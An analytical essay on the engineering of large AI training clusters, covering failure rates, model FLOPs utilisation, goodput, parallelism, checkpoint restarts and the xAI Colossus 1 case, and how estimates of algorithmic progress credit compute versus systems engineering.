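Glenn Lockwood helped design and support clusters of this kind at Microsoft, which built OpenAI's. His *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) describes keeping one running. The GPUs were among the first off the production line, and nearly everything around them was also new, from the network cards to the packaging. Rare faults that factory tests had missed appeared as soon as training began. Some produced error messages that nobody had seen before, so no automatic system could respond to them. Specialists had to watch the run day and night, and the GPUs cost money even when they weren't working.

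Courses for newcomers reflect the same priorities. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, at Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) set aside about 30 minutes for starting a run and 60 for keeping it going.

Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. In StationLM's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* (2026), a transcript of an OpenAI podcast, the engineer Greg Steinbrecher explains that doubling the size of a system halves the average time between failures if the failures are independent. If one GPU and its connections failed once in five years, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 44 hours, and one of 100,000 about every 26 minutes. Because the chips work in step, a single failure can delay all of them.

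Lockwood concludes that AI no longer needs such machines. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on an enormous cluster, and the model disappointed people. The company's first reasoning model impressed them, and he infers that it was trained on a smaller, older machine. His data on a couple of dozen production training runs also suggest that developers now prefer to train moderately sized models for hours or days. In his view, companies are still building giant clusters mostly because they committed to them years ago.

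He does grant them one advantage, speed. A run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs would take about three days on 100,000 if scaling were perfectly efficient. The developer would also find out much sooner if the run was going wrong.

His conclusion warrants caution. Lockwood now works for VAST, which sells data-storage systems, and if the runs he examined belong to its customers, they may not be typical of those at the leading laboratories. He put the talk together in 90 minutes and described it as a mixture of fact, extrapolation and opinion.

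Evidence published in the same month, May 2026, contradicts the wider claim. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) describes pre-training jobs at OpenAI on 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an outside estimate, puts the largest pre-training runs of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 to match the growth of earlier GPT models, but OpenAI chose to use less. If both figures are roughly right, developers skipped that scale in 2025 and reached it a year later.

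A run of that size does need a giant cluster. If each GPU did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run would take about four years on 10,000 GPUs and five months on 100,000. Speed therefore determines whether the largest runs are practical, though Lockwood treats it as a convenience.

Lockwood also thought the industry could now wait longer for new network protocols, the rules by which machines exchange data, but OpenAI was already relying on one. According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), a single network failure would often crash a training job or stall it for many seconds while the switches worked out new routes. Over two years, the company and five partners developed a protocol called MRC, which spreads the pieces of each transfer over hundreds of paths. Each piece carries the memory address where it belongs, so the pieces can arrive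 in any order. If one goes missing, the sender stops using that path, resends the piece by another, and later tests whether the old path has recovered.

During the 50,000-GPU job, a faulty optical component repeatedly cut off four links. The job slowed by about a quarter for a minute, then returned to full speed. During the 75,000-GPU job, engineers had to reboot four switches but didn't need to stop training. Araujo and colleagues are reporting on their own invention, and could compare it directly with the older protocol only on small test systems. Still, a single broken link might previously have brought down production runs like these.

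MRC also works around network errors nobody has seen before, because it doesn't need to diagnose them. If data stops arriving by one path, MRC uses another. MRC wouldn't have helped with the PyTorch bug, because chips can add numbers up wrongly even when the network delivers them correctly.

Tootoonchian, a co-author of the paper, had named fault tolerance as what OpenAI needed for its next tenfold increase in scale. About a year later, the protocol was in use on the company's largest Nvidia clusters, and OpenAI had released the specification publicly. Araujo and colleagues designed the protocol so that very small teams could run the networks of several supercomputers. Scarce expertise was now built into the equipment, but this took six companies two years, and Steinbrecher's team is still on call at night for the big runs. Shilov reports that software is becoming more important again as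 clusters of more than 100,000 chips spread across several sites, and that engineers will have to learn how connections between distant data centres fail.

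## How much of a cluster's computing power reaches the model

How much engineers matter depends partly on how much computing power a cluster loses without them. A simple formula gives the amount of calculation that ends up in the finished model:

useful FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × MFU × goodput

The first three terms describe the chips a company has bought and how long it runs them, while the last two depend largely on its engineers. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed used for calculations the model itself requires. Goodput is the share of elapsed time spent on training steps that count towards the final model, which excludes time lost to failures and restarts.

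Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At peak speed, the chips would do 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If 40% of that reaches the model, the model gets 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and if only 11% does, it gets 8.6 × 10²⁵. The difference is 3.6-fold, or nearly ten months of growth in compute at Epoch AI's rate of five times a year. By Lu's formula, the extra compute would reduce the model's error above the floor by about 8%.

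### What the two measures count

Google introduced MFU in its 2022 paper on the language model PaLM (NVIDIA, 2026). MFU is the number of tokens processed per second multiplied by the FLOP the model needs per token, divided by the chips' combined peak speed. Earlier papers mostly used a measure that counts every operation the chips perform, including recalculating results that were discarded to save memory. That measure can rise without training getting any faster.

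Whether an MFU figure includes time lost to crashes depends on how the developer measured it. If the developer measured tokens per second while the run was going smoothly, the figure excludes that time and must be multiplied by goodput to account for it. If the developer divided total tokens by total time since the run began, crashes have already lowered the figure, and multiplying by goodput would count them twice.

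The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pre-training Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs over 21.9 days. MFU was 21% when the run was going smoothly but averaged 18% over all steps, because the GPUs took a while to get back to full speed after each restart. Goodput was 77%, so useful work came to about 14% of peak (0.18 × 0.77).

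A separate estimate gives nearly the same answer. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. That is 13% of the 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP the GPUs could have done at peak. Applying the 21% figure to the whole run would overestimate Beam's training compute by more than 60%.

Developers can also get their own MFU wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared the MFU that training programs at NVIDIA reported with readings from counters built into the chips. One job on 288 GPUs reported an MFU of 54% and appeared to be among the best in the fleet. The corrected figure was 18%, because the job's software had overcounted the operations the model needed by a factor of about three.

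### Splitting a model across chips

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. Besides the parameters, the training program must store the optimiser's running averages for each parameter and usually a more precise copy of the parameters. Beam's full training state took up 7.7 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 27 GPUs before any computation began. Engineers get around this by sharding the state, so each chip stores one slice and fetches other slices from other chips when it needs them.

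Chips must also store intermediate results from the forward pass, which makes the predictions, until the backward pass uses them to calculate the corrections. If memory runs short, a chip can discard these results and recalculate them, but this can increase the arithmetic by up to a third, and MFU excludes the extra work. Lambda, which sells GPU computing, says a memory shortage also forces each GPU to work on smaller batches.

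Sharding solves the memory problem by creating more traffic between chips. Engineers have four main ways to divide the work, and large runs usually combine several:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups add up their corrections once per step.
- Tensor parallelism divides the large multiplications within a layer, so the chips have to exchange results at every layer.
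- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, which pass their results along like workers on an assembly line.
- Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Tokens have to travel to the right experts and back.

The best combination depends on the network. Reflection's GPUs could exchange data about 18 times as fast within a rack as between racks, so its engineers kept the tensor and expert traffic inside racks. In Meta's clusters, a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). Meta therefore sends only data-parallel traffic between buildings, because delays affect it least. Assigning machines to a job at random on a 512-GPU cluster can make the job two to three times slower, according to *The Hitchhiker's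 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

Pipelines also waste time at the start and end of each step, when some chips have nothing to do. If a pipeline has p stages and its share of the batch is split into m pieces, the fraction of time lost in the simplest schedule is (p − 1)/(m + p − 1). With four stages and 12 pieces, that is 3/15, or 20%, in the middle of the 15% to 25% range that *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives for a pipeline of that length. Splitting the same work into 48 pieces would reduce the loss to about 6%, though chips run less efficiently on very small pieces.

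If the developer doubles the number of pipelines but keeps the batch and piece size the same, each pipeline gets six pieces instead of 12, and the idle share rises to 33%. MFU can therefore fall as a cluster grows even if nothing breaks. A bigger batch would help, but only up to a point, because very large batches make poorer use of the data.

Engineers can hide much of the delay from the remaining traffic by having chips send data while they calculate, but this is easy to get wrong. In Beam's code, a normalisation routine took up so much of each GPU that the communication routines had to wait, and replacing it shortened every step by 10%. At NVIDIA, someone left a debugging option on in the code for a robotics model, and the GPUs spent most of each step checking their messages over a slow channel. Turning it off raised utilisation 2.5-fold.

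When engineers get all this right, the losses can be modest. NVIDIA reports that in a standard benchmark, ten times as many GPUs (5,120 instead of 512) trained a model about 8.5 times as fast. The larger run tested communication between the GPUs, but it lasted only ten minutes, which is hardly long enough to test reliability.

### Slow memory and shorter numbers

A chip can lose time even when it isn't waiting for another chip. NVIDIA's post cites a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. Most other operations, such as normalisation, do little arithmetic on a lot of data, so during them the chip spends its time fetching and storing numbers.

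The usual remedy is to fuse several operations into one, so that intermediate results stay in the chip's small, fast memory. Attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others, benefits most. For a passage of 8,192 tokens, each layer can compute many tables of about 67 million scores each. Simple code writes each table to main memory and reads it back. Fused attention code, such as FlashAttention, works through each table in small blocks without ever storing the whole table.

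New chips often need new versions of such code. When Reflection moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, its engineers found a bug in FlashAttention-4 that affected the model design they were using. In a small example of Hooker's hardware lottery, they switched to a design that more of the available code supported, and saw no loss of quality.

Faster chips also make slow memory a bigger problem. If BERT ran on a chip that multiplied matrices twice as fast but moved data no faster, the whole job would run only 1.4 times as fast, and MFU would fall by more than a quarter. Without further engineering work, utilisation would fall each time a company upgraded to such chips.

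Engineers can also speed up calculations by using shorter numbers. An H100, NVIDIA's main AI chip before Blackwell, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, and Blackwell chips also support 4-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are less precise, so the software gives each small block of numbers a shared scale factor and keeps the most sensitive calculations in a longer format. Processing the scale factors takes time. In Pedersen and colleagues' tests on large matrices, going from 16 bits to 4 made multiplication about 3.4 times as fast, compared with a fourfold increase in rated speed.

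MFU figures are hard to compare across number formats, because halving the number of bits doubles the peak speed that developers divide by. Ceramic's *the yield rate of large training clusters* puts typical MFU at 40% for 16-bit training. For mixture-of-experts models trained in 8 bits, such as DeepSeek's and Llama 4, it gives 20%, which is about the same amount of useful work per second. During one of NVIDIA's runs on 6,144 GPUs, engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of formats to 16 bits only, and MFU went up although the training speed hardly changed.

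Newer chips can also do more training at a lower MFU. Beam's 21% MFU, on a chip much faster than the H100, works out to about 470 trillion useful FLOP/s per GPU. Meta trained Llama 3 on H100s at about 40% and got roughly 400 trillion.

### Time lost to failures

The main protection against failures is the checkpoint, a saved copy of everything needed to resume a run. *MoFa* (2025) lists its contents as the parameters, the state of the optimiser and the seeds of the random number generators. After a crash, the training program goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. Meta's training run for the largest version of Llama 3 had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours.

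Reloading the checkpoint accounts for only part of the time lost in a restart. Beam's run restarted 103 times. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new step, and more than half of that was spent detecting the failure, shutting down and finding machines to use. The GPUs then took another 34 minutes to return to 90% of normal speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before it had fully recovered.

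Reflection's engineers collected fixes during the run and applied them together before the last fifth of it. They adjusted the alarms, changed how often the program saved checkpoints, and improved the detection of faulty hardware. Goodput rose from 73% to 92%, or about a quarter more training time from the same GPUs.

Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. Meta's training job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. Reconnecting the GPUs takes about 200 seconds at that scale, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000, and a full restart takes up to ten minutes. That can leave only eight minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%.

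The estimated failure rate for the cluster of 100,000 GPUs is higher than simple scaling would suggest. The job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, the same rate would give the larger cluster a failure about every 50 minutes. Either the larger cluster's GPUs fail more often, or the estimate includes faults that the smaller job's figure leaves out.

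Meta avoided restarting the whole cluster by dividing it into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group goes offline, and the others continue with a slightly smaller batch. The repaired group copies the current parameters from a healthy group while the rest work on the next step. At the end of that step, it contributes a correction of zero, then receives the same combined correction as the other groups, so all the copies match again. In measurements on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay to three minutes, and Salpekar and colleagues put effective training time at 80%. They found no significant effect on the model when they tested whether the method harms it, but they ran that test on only 256 GPUs.

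Google made a similar change for Gemini 2.5. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a local failure had previously made healthy machines wait ten minutes or more. The new system dropped the affected slice of chips and continued after tens of seconds, at about 97% of its usual speed. The chips spent 93.4% of the run calculating. For the share of time spent calculating, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives 97% for Gemini 1.0, which Google trained on a smaller scale. Goodput thus fell slightly between the two runs, even though the engineers had much better tools for the second.

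Faulty chips can also cause silent errors, as the PyTorch bug did in the GPT-4.5 run. Google expected such errors to affect the training of Gemini 1.0 every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). At Meta, seven machines caused 37 interruptions from numerical errors, and engineers took several hours to several days to find each cause. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly became enormous. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes the usual way to find faults as reading logs or stopping the whole cluster to test it, which can also take days. ByteDance built an automatic system to shorten these searches.

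### What developers have published

Small clusters avoid many of these problems. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports an MFU of about 50% for medium-sized models on four H100s, though the smallest and largest models did much worse. Lambda gives 35% to 45% as the usual range for large language models.

Company-wide averages are lower. Pedersen and colleagues reviewed several of NVIDIA's own clusters and found that training jobs averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35% to 50% they considered healthy. According to the machine-written summary of NVIDIA's December 2026 post, ordinary language-model training averaged 17.2% across a much larger set of measurements, while the best-tuned runs reached 30% to 40%. NVIDIA designs the chips, so lack of knowledge about them can't be the whole explanation. Many of its jobs are experiments, and few researchers will spend a week tuning code they plan to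 run for a day.

| Run or fleet | Chips | MFU | Goodput or failures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 (2023) | Large TPU v4 fleet | Not given | 97% | *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,384 | About 40% | 419 unexpected failures in 54 days | Ceramic; *MoFa* |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Several pods of 8,960 | Not given | 93% | *Gemini 2.5* |
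| Meta training job (2026) | About 32,000 | Not given | 95–97% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Meta, larger cluster (2026) | About 100,000 | Not given | 44% with full restarts, 80% with the new method | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 | 21% steady, 18% average | 77%, with 103 restarts in 21.9 days | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | Up to 512 | 21% | Not given | *EngGPT2* |
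| Neurograf (2026) | 4 | About 50% at best | Not given | *Neurograf v1* |
| NVIDIA training jobs (2026) | Many jobs of different sizes | 17–20% | Not given | NVIDIA; Pedersen and colleagues |

The developers used different chips, number formats and definitions, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does suggest that a developer's experience matters as well as the size of its cluster. Meta lost 3% to 5% of its time on about 32,000 GPUs, while Reflection, which was training its first open model, lost 23% on 6,144. Part of Reflection's loss came from using the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. Without those days, it would have lost about 17%, still far more than Meta.

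### xAI and Colossus 1

Elon Musk's xAI became the best-known case of low utilisation in 2026. The Information reported that the company had around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs and that its MFU had recently been about 11%, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called this appallingly low, but also said that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%.

Other outlets then compared the 11% with figures for Meta and Google. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives 43% for Meta and 46% for Google. The headline attributes these figures to the companies' fleets, but the article doesn't say where they come from or what they cover. They probably describe single runs, because they are close to what developers report for single, well-tuned runs, such as Llama 3's 40%, and more than twice NVIDIA's averages for its own fleets.

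The 11%, however, looks like an average for the whole company. The Information reported it alongside xAI's total number of GPUs, and attributed low utilisation partly to the uneven pace of research, since chips do little while researchers study results and decide what to try next. A fairer comparison is with NVIDIA's fleet averages of 17% to 20%, which are less than twice as high. That gap would fall within the factor of two that people who see engineering as part of scaling could accept, whereas 43% and 46% are about four times as high as xAI's figure. The memo may have defined MFU differently, so even the comparison with NVIDIA is rough.

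Mujtaba also treats 11% of peak speed as 11% of the chips, and calculates that xAI was using the equivalent of about 60,000 GPUs. That is a fair way to express the output, but the other 490,000 weren't necessarily switched off. A GPU running at 11% of its peak can be in use all day and spend much of that time waiting for memory or for other GPUs.

In May 2026 SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, leased its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic, a direct competitor. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that SpaceX had struggled to use the site for its own Grok models. The company wanted to connect it to two other sites more than ten miles away, but ran into delays on the links, an ageing network and a mixture of chip generations. Distance alone shouldn't have prevented this, since Google trained Gemini 2.5 across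 several data centres.

Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* mainly blames the mixture of chips for the 11%. It cites an estimate by the South Korean firm Mirae Asset Securities that Colossus 1 had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. In a synchronised run, the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones.

Waiting for slower chips can explain only a small part of an 89% loss. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, and a GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast. Only one chip in 11 is a GB200, so if every GB200 slowed to the speed of an H100, the cluster would still have 88% of its combined peak. The mix of chips may have caused other problems, since engineers had to maintain software for several kinds at once. The 11% figure also seems to cover more than twice as many GPUs as Colossus 1 contained.

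Anthropic had a less demanding use for the site. It said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that the more than 220,000 GPUs would directly improve capacity for Claude's paying subscribers. That means inference, the running of finished models. A copy of a model for inference can fit on a few chips (Beam needs four or eight GPUs, depending on the number format), and the copies don't have to wait for one another, so a slow chip delays only a few users. Anthropic didn't rule out training there, but that wasn't its stated purpose.

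SpaceX was also continuing to train models. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Musk as saying that the company had already moved training to Colossus 2, a newer site with more uniform chips. He had an obvious interest in presenting the lease this way, but his account fits the rest of the evidence.

The case gives some support to the view that engineering is scarce. SpaceX had ample money and one of the world's largest collections of GPUs, yet it could not easily make its sites work as one cluster. The chips kept most of their value, however, because somebody else could use them for easier work, and SpaceX could afford to start again with better hardware. The shortage of engineering delayed the company and changed its plan, but did not stop it from scaling up.

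### How far utilisation can rise

Raising utilisation from 40% to 100% would increase useful compute only 2.5 times, which is about seven months of growth at Epoch AI's rate. Real chips can't reach 100%. When Pedersen and colleagues had an H100 do nothing but multiply large matrices, limits on power and heat kept its clock at an average of 1,352 megahertz, below the 1,830 used to calculate its rated peak. Even perfect software would therefore have reached only 74% of the peak on this task, less than twice as much as a run at 40%.

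Shorter number formats can add more, but going from 16 bits to 4 gives at most a fourfold gain, and developers can't keep halving 4 bits. Published MFU figures don't show a rising trend either. They were around 40% for Llama 3 and around 20% for Beam and EngGPT2, although different chips and model designs explain part of the fall. Higher utilisation can give a company a useful lead for a year, but it can't produce fivefold growth year after year.

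Keeping utilisation steady still takes a lot of work because clusters keep growing. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reports that the renamed company was heading for 1.44 million GPUs, nearly three times the number it had when the 11% figure came out. A company will not use all its GPUs for one run, but its largest runs tend to grow as it adds more.

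By Meta's figures, the gain from a larger cluster depends heavily on new engineering. At 96% goodput, 32,000 GPUs do the work of about 31,000 that never fail. If Meta had moved to 100,000 GPUs and kept its old method of restarting, they would have done the work of 44,000, which is only 1.4 times as much work from about three times the chips. With the new method, they would have done the work of 80,000.

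The extra 36,000 GPUs' worth of work from that improvement would cost $140 million to $200 million a month to rent. This estimate uses Constantin's figure of $1.25 billion a month for Anthropic's payment to SpaceX. Anthropic announced about 220,000 GPUs, while *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives roughly 325,000 across the Colossus sites. The price was therefore between about $3,800 and $5,700 per GPU per month. Such savings give companies a strong reason to pay engineers for these improvements, which is consistent with the argument from money.

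But if Meta doubled its cluster again and the GPUs were no more reliable, a failure would occur every nine minutes. The old method, with restarts of up to ten minutes, would make almost no progress. The new method would still work, but if each failure wasted as much time as before, goodput would drop from 80% to about 60%. Engineers would have to find another improvement, probably while dealing with the unfamiliar faults of new hardware that Lockwood described.

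A forecaster who assumes that utilisation will stay at 40% is therefore relying on engineering work that nobody has done yet. This is a reasonable assumption for the leading companies, given the record so far. But a fall in goodput from 96% to 80% would cancel about six weeks of growth at Epoch AI's rate. A fall to 44%, the level Meta faced without its new method, would cancel nearly six months.

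## What measurements of AI progress credit to compute and to engineering

Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how much of AI's progress came from more compute and how much from better methods. Most of their results seem to favour Sutton, and one group attributes 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. But most of these researchers had no separate data on systems engineering, so their estimates include its effects in other categories, and which category depends on how each researcher counts compute.

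### Three gains in the accounts

Researchers usually work with two quantities, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so a training recipe that needs half as much compute is twice as efficient. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who uses ten times the physical compute with a recipe three times as efficient has 30 times the effective compute.

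Suppose a developer's cluster could do 10²⁵ FLOP during a training run if every chip worked at peak speed, but the run achieves only 20% of that, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Before the next run, engineers double utilisation by rewriting the code that passes data between chips, and the developer uses the time saved to train on twice as many tokens. Outsiders rarely know a company's utilisation, so they usually estimate compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. By that estimate, compute has doubled to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An observer who instead multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the length of the run would get 10²⁵ FLOP both times, and would conclude that the developer's algorithms had become twice as efficient.

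The engineers also fix a bug that gave the network slightly wrong information about token order. The model now makes smaller errors with the same number of FLOP. If its error above the floor falls by 4%, the fix has the same effect as doubling the compute in Lu's example, and both observers would record a doubling of algorithmic efficiency.

Engineers running a routine test then find a batch of faulty chips that would have ruined the model halfway through training. They replace the chips, and the run finishes normally. Neither observer records the replacement, because the model has the same parameters, tokens and error as it would have had with sound chips. The developer would not have published a ruined model, so the data contain no failed run for comparison.

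| Engineers' work | Compute counted as 6 × parameters × tokens | Compute counted as chips × peak speed × time |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling utilisation | Twice the compute | Twice the algorithmic efficiency |
| Fixing a bug that raised the error | Twice the algorithmic efficiency | Twice the algorithmic efficiency |
| Preventing a failure that would have ended the run | No change | No change |

Both observers agree that effective compute has risen fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, the first would attribute half the gain to compute and the second none of it, and neither would be wrong. If the developer had instead used the faster code to finish the original run in half the time, the first observer would have recorded no gain from the code, even though the developer's chip bill would have halved.

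Almost all the studies below count compute the first way. This builds into their data the view that engineering is part of scaling, because their compute figures already include any gains from engineers' work to keep chips busy.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describes how this hides continuing work. A company's engineers may work hard all year to stop utilisation falling as the cluster grows. If utilisation is then the same as last year and the models are much bigger, the company seems from outside to have made no algorithmic progress and only bought more compute.

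Mixing the two counts leads to a different error. In an example adapted from Byrnes, a company running at 60% utilisation doubles its number of chips. Delays in the larger network cut utilisation to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. The company now does twice as much useful calculation as before. But if it reports the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, and somebody multiplies that by the doubling of chips, they get a threefold increase.

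In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that algorithmic progress was worth about a fourfold gain each year. Byrnes suspects that this kind of double counting explains part of that figure. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model, while Amodei has led such work for years. Amodei may also have included gains from better data. Even so, a forecaster who takes an efficiency figure from a company and a compute figure from elsewhere needs to know which of them includes utilisation.

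### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known measurement comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, with each model's size, amount of training data and prediction error on standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law in which the year of publication acts like extra resources:

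error = A ÷ (N × g)^α + B ÷ (D × h)^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The multipliers g and h grow by a constant percentage each year, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. In the formula, a model from 2020 is therefore equivalent to a larger model from 2014 trained on more data. Anything that made newer models better for a given N and D raises the estimates of g and h, and Ho and colleagues call the result algorithmic progress.

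They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of error had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of roughly five to 14 months. The central estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, though later papers often describe that gain as covering 2012 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, so it accounts for slightly under two thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. A separate calculation attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to compute.

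Ho and colleagues called the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation, and no gain they observed in their data reached even 10,000-fold. Developers also tended to introduce better algorithms and larger models at the same time, so it is hard to tell which lowered the error.

Systems engineering barely appears as a separate factor in this method. The paper mentions FlashAttention among the algorithmic innovations of the period. But FlashAttention calculates the same attention scores faster, so it leaves the error unchanged for a given N and D. It can affect the estimate only if the developer uses the time saved to train a bigger model or train on more data, and the benefit then counts as compute in the formula.

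The method also assumes that every developer was equally good in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains why this could distort the results. If the developers with the best engineers and recipes also train on the most data, their models have lower errors for both reasons, but the researcher sees only the amount of data and gives it all the credit. The researcher can also give data too little credit, because a developer with an excellent recipe may already be ahead of its rivals and see no need to pay for more data.

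Whitfill ran simulations with algorithmic progress set to 45% a year. The method's estimate was only 16.5% a year when better recipes tended to be used with more data (a correlation of 0.5), but 93% when they tended to be used with less (a correlation of −0.5).

Whitfill also compared the fitted value of β with the results of controlled experiments, which avoid this problem because the researcher keeps the algorithm fixed. The experiments gave about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues found about 0.04, a low value they had attributed to the range of model sizes in their data. Taken at face value, the difference means Ho's group overestimated the rate of progress about ninefold. At a ninth of the rate, the gain over the whole period would be about threefold instead of 22,000-fold. That seems too low given the results of later experiments, and Whitfill calls the comparison a first pass.

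Anson Ho has since accepted much of this. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, he calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. Published estimates for pre-training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year once he includes their margins of error. His best guess for all stages of training is about tenfold, with a range of twofold to 50-fold.

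*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer method that avoids part of the problem. It compares models of different sizes within the same family, such as Meta's Llama 2, to measure the effect of compute when the recipe stays the same. It then attributes the remaining progress of leading models to better recipes, and estimates that progress at about sixfold a year. But the three families gave such different results that the estimate's range runs from no progress to 50-fold.

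### Better data inside algorithmic efficiency

Even a precise figure for algorithmic efficiency would include gains that don't come from algorithms. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that researchers use the term for whatever progress remains after they have accounted for compute. He thinks most of this remainder comes from better training data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest size, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, compared with 3.7 times for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025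 recipe.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. They think its main value was making more compute usable. Much of the research on models and systems removed limits on stability, memory and communication. An experiment with 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/300,000 of the compute used for Beam, rarely runs into these limits.

Their caution is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it, because nobody tried to train a frontier-sized model with the 2019 recipe. The larger gain from data may also depend on model size, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may benefit from more text even if some of it is poor.

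### Gains that need compute to appear

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold figure. They ran ablations, which remove or replace one component of a system to measure how much worse it gets. The components they changed included the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, normalisation, and the way the network represents the order of tokens.

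Most of these changes saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, they produced a gain of only 7.9-fold in small models. (An LSTM reads a passage one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it.) Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding estimates from other papers for better data, tokenizers and mixtures of experts, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

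They found most of the missing gain by training LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The error above the floor fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is compute. With these exponents, halving that error takes about 1,700 times the compute for a transformer and about 31,000 times for an LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target error was lowered.

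Measured algorithmic progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. If developers had kept the 2017 transformer design unchanged and trained it with more compute each year, its measured efficiency relative to an LSTM would have kept rising, although nobody had improved the algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

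The second large gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a formula for dividing extra compute between a bigger model and more data. By their formula, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as big but use only 1.9 times as many tokens. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should each increase to about 3.2 times their previous level, a result known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to running small experiments, leaving some parameters out of the calculations, and raising the learning rate poorly at the start of training.

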